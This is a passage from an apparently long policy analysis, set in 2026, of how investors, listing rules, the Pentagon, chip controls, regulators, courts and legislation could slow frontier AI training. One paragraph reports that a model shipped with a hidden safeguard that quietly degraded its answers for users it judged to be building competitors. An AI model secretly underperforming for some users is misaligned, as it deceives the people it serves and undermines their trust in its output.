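Anthropic could afford the total of roughly $10 billion. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, reports that the company expected to keep about $117 billion from its public offering and a simultaneous private share sale. Added to the $131 billion Mowshowitz counted earlier, this makes almost $250 billion, so the halt would use about 4% of Anthropic's savings. The estimate would be too low if many customers left for a competitor during the delay.

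Some contracts could make a delay more expensive. Rijo found that Google could make up to $30 billion of its funding conditional on revenue targets, which a long delay might cause Anthropic to miss. Zinner reports that only $10 billion of Google's conditional financing remained by late November, because Google had invested $10 billion by buying shares and another part was already gone from the total. The notes that Anthropic can use to pay Broadcom's chip rent carry 9% interest, or 13% if they are issued while Anthropic is in breach of the agreement. On $10 billion of notes, the difference would be $400 million a year. A halt to one training run would not obviously put Anthropic in breach.

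A lasting halt to all research, by contrast, would leave Anthropic paying about $51 billion in a year, at the same 73% share, for computers it had meant to use for research. It would have to find other uses for them or use up its savings while its rivals improved their models.

OpenAI's directors have the stronger legal reason to order a halt, but the company would find it harder to pay for one. It was already losing $10.9 billion a quarter, and it would still owe most of its computing costs during a halt. A 90-day halt would therefore make OpenAI seek new funding sooner, and the investors it approached could ask it to resume the training run.

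### Whether a stock-market listing helps

Supporters of listing can point to the disclosures it required of Anthropic. In early October, loops complained that the trust agreement was secret and that outsiders could not tell how secure the trust was. Less than three weeks later, Anthropic filed the agreement with its prospectus, along with contracts covering much of its financing. Directors, journalists and lawmakers can now check which promises are legally binding.

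However, Anthropic blacked out large parts of the commercial contracts, as securities rules allow for confidential terms that a company considers immaterial. Rijo lists Google's revenue targets among the blacked-out terms. Investors therefore know that Anthropic could lose some of Google's money because of a delay, but not how long the delay would have to be.

Disclosure can change a company's behaviour quickly if it covers that behaviour. In June 2026 Anthropic released a model, Fable 5, with a hidden safeguard that worsened its answers when it classified someone as using it to build a competing system. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* reports that researchers found the safeguard within hours in the model's 319-page technical description. About a day later Anthropic apologised and made the safeguard visible to users, but kept the restriction. Neither a technical description of this kind nor a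 stock-market filing has to report that managers considered stopping a training run and decided against it.

Shareholder suits can also punish a board that ignores safety. After two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people, shareholders sued the directors for failing to monitor the aircraft's safety. A Delaware judge let the case go ahead in 2021, and the directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid. Boeing also agreed to add a director with safety experience. The threat of a similar suit could persuade AI companies' directors to ask for better risk reports, but the Boeing case depended on deaths that had already happened.

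Lawsuits may even discourage companies from making firm safety promises. If a listed company promises to pause under certain conditions but then continues, and its share price falls, investors can sue it for misleading them. Its lawyers will therefore probably prefer that it promise only to consider pausing.

One argument is that listing makes a pause less likely because a pause could lower the share price. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* cites an estimate by the research firm PitchBook that Anthropic would need $345 billion to $450 billion of revenue in 2030 to justify its May valuation of $965 billion. Buyers at the offer price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. A delayed model could make Anthropic miss analysts' forecasts, and its staff and founders would lose money when the shares fell.

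Disappointed public shareholders cannot vote Amodei out, which should protect a pause from the worst of this pressure. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that the company's duty to the public could make some investors value its shares less. By early December the shares were trading well above the offer price, so buyers either accepted the duty or did not expect it to cost them much.

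Pressure for quarterly profits may also delay training and speed up releases. John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Shiva Rajgopal surveyed 401 financial executives for *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting* (2005). About 80% would cut spending on items such as research, advertising and maintenance to meet an earnings target, and 55% would delay a new project. An AI company behaving in the same way might postpone an expensive training run, release a finished model early, and cut safety research, which brings in no revenue in the same quarter.

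Anthropic removed its commitment to pause while it was still raising money privately, nine months before it listed, so a company can abandon such a promise even without public shareholders. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* says the strongest evidence against its pessimism would be a listed Anthropic delaying something important and telling its shareholders why. By early December the company had been listed for about two weeks, too short a time to test how investors would react to such a delay.

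## What governments can withhold when they do not pay for the research

Governments have stopped expensive research before, most easily when they were paying for it. The Superconducting Super Collider was to be the world's most powerful particle accelerator, built in an 87-kilometre underground ring near Waxahachie, Texas. Congress funded it in yearly instalments, so it could reconsider the project every year. *Tunnel Visions* (2015), a history by Michael Riordan, Lillian Hoddeson and Adrienne Kolb, describes how support faded. The estimated cost rose from $4.4 billion in 1987 to around $11 billion, foreign governments contributed little of the money the United States had counted on, and the end of the Cold War weakened the case for spending on scientific prestige.

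The House of Representatives voted to end the Superconducting Super Collider in 1992, but the Senate restored its funding. In October 1993 the House voted against it again, by 282 votes to 143, and this time the Senate gave in. The builders had already spent about $2 billion and dug more than 20 kilometres of tunnel. Congress gave them $640 million to close it down.

Opponents of the Texas collider could stop it by winning one year's vote in Congress, without proving that it would harm anyone. No investor was going to supply the missing money, because the collider had nothing to sell. The cancellation delayed the discovery of the Higgs boson, which had been one of the main reasons for the project, but did not prevent it. Physicists found the particle in 2012 using a less powerful accelerator that the European laboratory CERN had built, partly with American money.

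No legislature votes on an AI developer's training budget. Anthropic spent roughly $22 billion on compute in the year to September 2026, close to the collider's last cost estimate of about $25 billion in today's money, and no public body had to approve it. Governments have other powers over such a company, but some of them affect only what it can sell, not how fast its models improve.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

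A government can refuse to buy from a developer. In 2026 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, did this to Anthropic and then went much further. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the dispute began. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn, officials told the company to remove its restrictions on military use and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic removed most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It did not think Claude was reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and it thought existing law had not anticipated what AI could do in surveillance.

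On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Amodei three days to agree. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, the Pentagon would label it a supply-chain risk and stop other agencies and military contractors from working with it. He said he might instead obtain Claude without the restrictions by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs. Rita Lin, the judge in the case, later pointed out that the second threat treated Anthropic as essential to national security rather than a danger to it.

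Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". In early March he formally designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the notice, Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the case against the company, emailed Amodei about a possible contract and said he thought they were "very close".

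Hegseth's order to contractors threatened training more than any of the other measures. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell cloud services to the Pentagon and computing capacity to Anthropic. Taken literally, the order would have made them choose between the two customers. Anthropic could have lost much of its compute within weeks, so the order gave the government more power over the company than any investor had.

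Lin suspended the federal ban, the order to contractors and one of the two designations on 26 March, and ruled against all three in August. She found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for publicly criticising it, and that the law Hegseth had cited did not let him forbid contractors from dealing with a company. The Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

The other designation survived because it rested on a 2018 law that only the federal appeals court in Washington could review. In April that court refused to suspend the designation, citing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. A week after Lin's August ruling, Michael said Anthropic was still a designated risk, the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic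 remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026) reported.

On 25 September the appeals court upheld the designation two to one. The majority accepted Hegseth's concern that an overly restricted model could shut down during a military operation, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains that the judges disagreed about what it means to "manipulate" a product. The majority thought the word could cover the way Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour in training, however good its intentions. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought it covered only subversive and deceptive acts. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the government's demands or risk the same label.

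Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case in October. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought the court probably would, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

The Pentagon's money mattered little to Anthropic. The agreement was worth at most $100 million a year on average, or about 0.15% of the company's annualised third-quarter revenue. The wider restrictions were more dangerous. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they had doubts about dealing with it, and the company feared losing several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. Instead, its quarterly revenue more than tripled between the first quarter and the third. But Lin had blocked most of the restrictions within a month, so this does not prove that Anthropic could have withstood them in full.

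The Pentagon, meanwhile, found other suppliers. OpenAI announced an agreement within hours of the break, and Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported that the department was close to moving all its classified AI work elsewhere. When a public buyer rejects one developer and pays another, the industry has as much money for training as before. The Pentagon also used its purchasing power to press a cautious developer for fewer restrictions, not for slower progress.

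### Permits and electricity

An AI company with plenty of cash still needs land, building permits and a lot of electricity. Local governments can refuse some of these, but they often lose to a determined company. *AI Data Centers and the Concentration of Wealth* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) describes one such case in Saline township, Michigan, where officials voted against a data centre backed by OpenAI and Oracle. The developers sued the town of 3,000 people and won a settlement that let construction go ahead.

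Schneier and Sanders think local campaigns work best against early, speculative proposals, which were relatively unlikely to be built anyway. Companies with well-funded projects can usually overcome opposition. The Trump administration has also signalled that it would override state objections and use federal land for data centres.

Permits affect how fast capabilities grow, because a data centre that opens a year late cannot train anything during that year. But a town can block a data centre only within its own borders. If a developer applies to ten towns and each independently has a 60% chance of refusing, the chance that all ten refuse is only about 0.6%. Towns base their decisions on electricity prices, land and noise, and seldom know which models a company would train there.

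### Chips as a control point

The US government has more control over chips. Since October 2022 it has required licences to sell the most advanced AI chips to China. These controls directly limit training abroad, but American developers can still buy as many chips as they can afford, and the controls may even increase the supply available to them.

Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, told the publication 36Kr in 2024 that the company's problem was the bans on advanced chips, and had never been money. Two years later, China's largest AI data centres were still far behind. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that one of them, Huawei's site in Horinger, had about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest.

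Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) made the first full case for using compute to govern AI in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips in buildings that use a lot of electricity, so it is hard to hide. Chips are physical objects, so a supplier can refuse to deliver them, whereas anyone can copy data or an algorithm. Inspectors can also count chips and estimate how many calculations they perform. Very few companies can make the chips. Nvidia designs most of the leading ones, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of them, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the most advanced machines that TSMC uses.

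A government could use these facts to learn who is training large models, direct compute towards safer or more useful projects, or enforce a limit. Sastry and colleagues also warned that these powers could threaten privacy and concentrate control in a few hands, and they advised governments to leave small users alone.

The argument holds regardless of how a developer raises money. Lenders are easier to replace than chip suppliers, because a company that cannot buy from TSMC's customers has almost no other source of leading chips. Anthropic's revenue lets it operate without new investors, but it still depends on Google, Amazon and Broadcom for chips.

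A change in US policy and chip smuggling have since weakened the case. In 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report training runs of more than 10²⁶ calculations to the government, but President Trump cancelled the order in January 2025. The Center for New American Security's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips into China in 2024.

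Better algorithms are a more lasting problem. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, matching a 2024 model that took 10²⁶ calculations to train would take only about 1.3 × 10²⁵ in 2026, so a law with a fixed threshold of 10²⁶ would not cover the newer model.

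A limit could still slow progress considerably. If the largest training runs use 4.5 times as much compute each year, and each unit of compute achieves 2.8 times as much, effective compute grows by

4.5 × 2.8 = 12.6 times a year.

If a government froze the size of training runs, effective compute would grow only 2.8-fold a year. Developers would need about two and a half years to make the progress they now make in one. The delay would be longer if new algorithms only help on larger computers. But a developer could find better algorithms sooner by shifting its compute to experiments. Experiments already used most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. A limit on all the compute a company owns or rents would be harder to get around than a limit on each run.

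### Consumer protection and the courts

The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive business practices without any new law. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the commission had sent Anthropic and OpenAI subpoenas for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Anthropic has acknowledged that the investigation could force it to change how it designs models, according to Axios.

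The Federal Trade Commission has sometimes made companies delete models they trained. In 2021 it ordered Everalbum, a photo app company, to delete facial-recognition models built with customers' pictures, because the company had misled customers about how it used them. A similar order against a leading AI developer would directly reduce its capabilities. But the commission would first have to show that the developer had deceived customers or treated them unfairly, and training a very large model is not in itself deceptive or unfair.

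Courts could in principle stop training altogether. In November 2026 Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued five AI developers in San Francisco under California's laws against unfair business practices, to block further development of the most advanced models. The complaint cites the companies' own warnings about the dangers of AI, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). Judges seldom halt a whole industry over harm that has not happened yet, so the nonprofits are unlikely to get everything they want.

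Plaintiffs more often win money, which restrains a company less as it grows. In 2025 Anthropic settled a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries, agreeing to pay $1.5 billion but keeping its models. The payment was about a third of its revenue for the year. At its third-quarter 2026 rate, Anthropic takes in that much in about eight days.

### The bills before Congress

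By December 2026, members of Congress had proposed several bills that would give the government power over training or release, but none had passed. One of them began as the Great American AI Act, a draft by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan that would have overridden some state AI laws. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, quoted by ArcaMax, welcomed the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but thought it did not do enough to justify overriding the states.

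The sponsors introduced a narrower bill in July, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, 2026). The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supported the bill, noted that it would still have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures. Trahan has since revised it. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) reports that neither the revised bill nor its two main rivals would override stronger state laws.

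| Proposal | Main powers | Stage affected |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Block dangerous models, without binding federal safety standards | Development or release, in the July version |
| MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff | Approve advanced models before release | Release |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Put government evaluators inside companies and require limits on how fast capabilities grow | Development |
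| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar | Ban superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits, and pause advanced development | Development |

Approval before release comes too late to stop a training run. If the government rejected a model under the MONITOR Act, the developer might still use it internally to help design the next one. The approval requirement would slow the developer mainly by delaying sales. If a model would have earned $5 billion a quarter, a six-month review would cost the developer $10 billion in revenue, about as much as Anthropic spent on compute in the third quarter of 2026.

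Evaluators inside a company could see a dangerous model before customers do. Anthropic has promised outside evaluators this kind of access, but a law requiring it would also apply to Anthropic's competitors and would not depend on Anthropic continuing to agree. Access alone would not let the evaluators stop a dangerous model, so they would need an official who could act on what they found.

The SAFE AI Act's limit on capability growth bears most directly on scaling, but it would be difficult to enforce because officials would need an accepted measure of how fast models are improving. METR's estimates of the acceleration at Anthropic ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the method, so a company accused of going too fast could probably cite a credible estimate in its favour. Most of the act's measures would also not take effect for 18 months. If Anthropic's compute kept quadrupling every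 year, it would have grown eightfold by then.

A ban would avoid some of these measurement problems but create others. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) argues that the bill's list of forbidden traits covers existing systems. Casar has called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress. This narrower ban would prohibit the core of Anthropic's business plan, but inspectors would have to decide when an engineer's use of Claude to write training code became forbidden self-improvement.

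### State laws that count revenue

While Congress debates, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that mostly make AI companies share information, and a company that follows them can train a model of any size. The heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), large developers must publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, within 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California. Illinois will also require yearly independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

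A revenue threshold brings a developer under the law at about the time it starts to need investors less, so some public scrutiny begins as scrutiny from investors fades. But the threshold misses a developer with plenty of investors' money and no sales. Safe Superintelligence, for example, had raised about $3 billion by spring 2025 without selling a product. Spending on compute would better indicate what such a company could build.

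The federal draft would have widened this gap. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that the state laws use revenue only to identify large developers, while the draft also excluded every developer with $50 million or less in revenue from its basic definition. A company with no revenue would have had no duties under that definition, however large its training runs.

The fines are small for the companies the laws cover. New York can charge up to $1 million for a first violation, and Anthropic earned that much about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. The laws' effect depends much more on companies' concern for their reputations and on what journalists, investors and lawmakers do with the information.

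### When the government needs the companies

Officials may hesitate to use any of these powers if they come to depend on AI companies, and the government's purchases already show this dependence. The US District Court for the Northern District of California noted that in April 2026, less than two months after Trump's ban, senior White House officials were discussing collaboration on Anthropic's new Mythos model. According to news reports, the National Security Agency and NASA had begun to use it. Even Trump's original order gave the Pentagon six months to stop using Claude and threatened Anthropic with prosecution if it did not help during that time.

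On the other hand, the Pentagon moved most of its work to other suppliers that year. A government can manage without one developer as long as a rival offers something similar. It would have much more trouble with a rule that slowed every leading developer at once, because switching suppliers would not help.

The government depends on AI companies much less for taxes and jobs. Corporate income tax provides only about a tenth of federal revenue, and companies that reinvest everything report little profit to tax. Schneier and Sanders say that data centres create very few jobs. That dependence could grow if AI replaced many workers and governments had to tax AI profits instead of wages, much as oil states rely on oil revenue.

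The US government has, however, started to take a share of chip sales. In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay it 15% of their revenue from certain chips sold to China in return for export licences. In December Trump offered to allow sales of a more powerful Nvidia chip for 25%. A government that earns money when it grants a licence has a reason to grant it, even if the licensing requirement is meant to keep the chips out of China.

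Schneier and Sanders want governments to tax AI computation so that the public shares the profits and companies pay for more of the environmental damage. A 10% tax on Anthropic's third-quarter compute would have raised about $1 billion, or 6% of its revenue. The tax would have made training somewhat more expensive, but also given the treasury an income that fell whenever training slowed.

Schneier and Sanders are more worried about political influence than about dependence. They report that political groups linked to Anthropic and OpenAI spent millions of dollars on a Democratic congressional primary in New York, on opposite sides of the debate about AI safety. They think both companies benefit from the idea that their products are uniquely powerful, and that this debate distracts voters from the concentration of wealth. The disagreement is hard to dismiss as marketing, since one side wants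 more regulation of training and the other wants less. But a company with billions in revenue can pay for a campaign on either side without asking investors.

A later essay, *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026), proposes public ownership if investors lose confidence. Congress could then vote on training budgets as it once voted on the Super Collider, but it would probably find it harder to refuse. Nobody outside physics relied on the unfinished collider, but if Congress refused to fund Anthropic, it would also have to answer to the thousands of businesses that use Claude every day.
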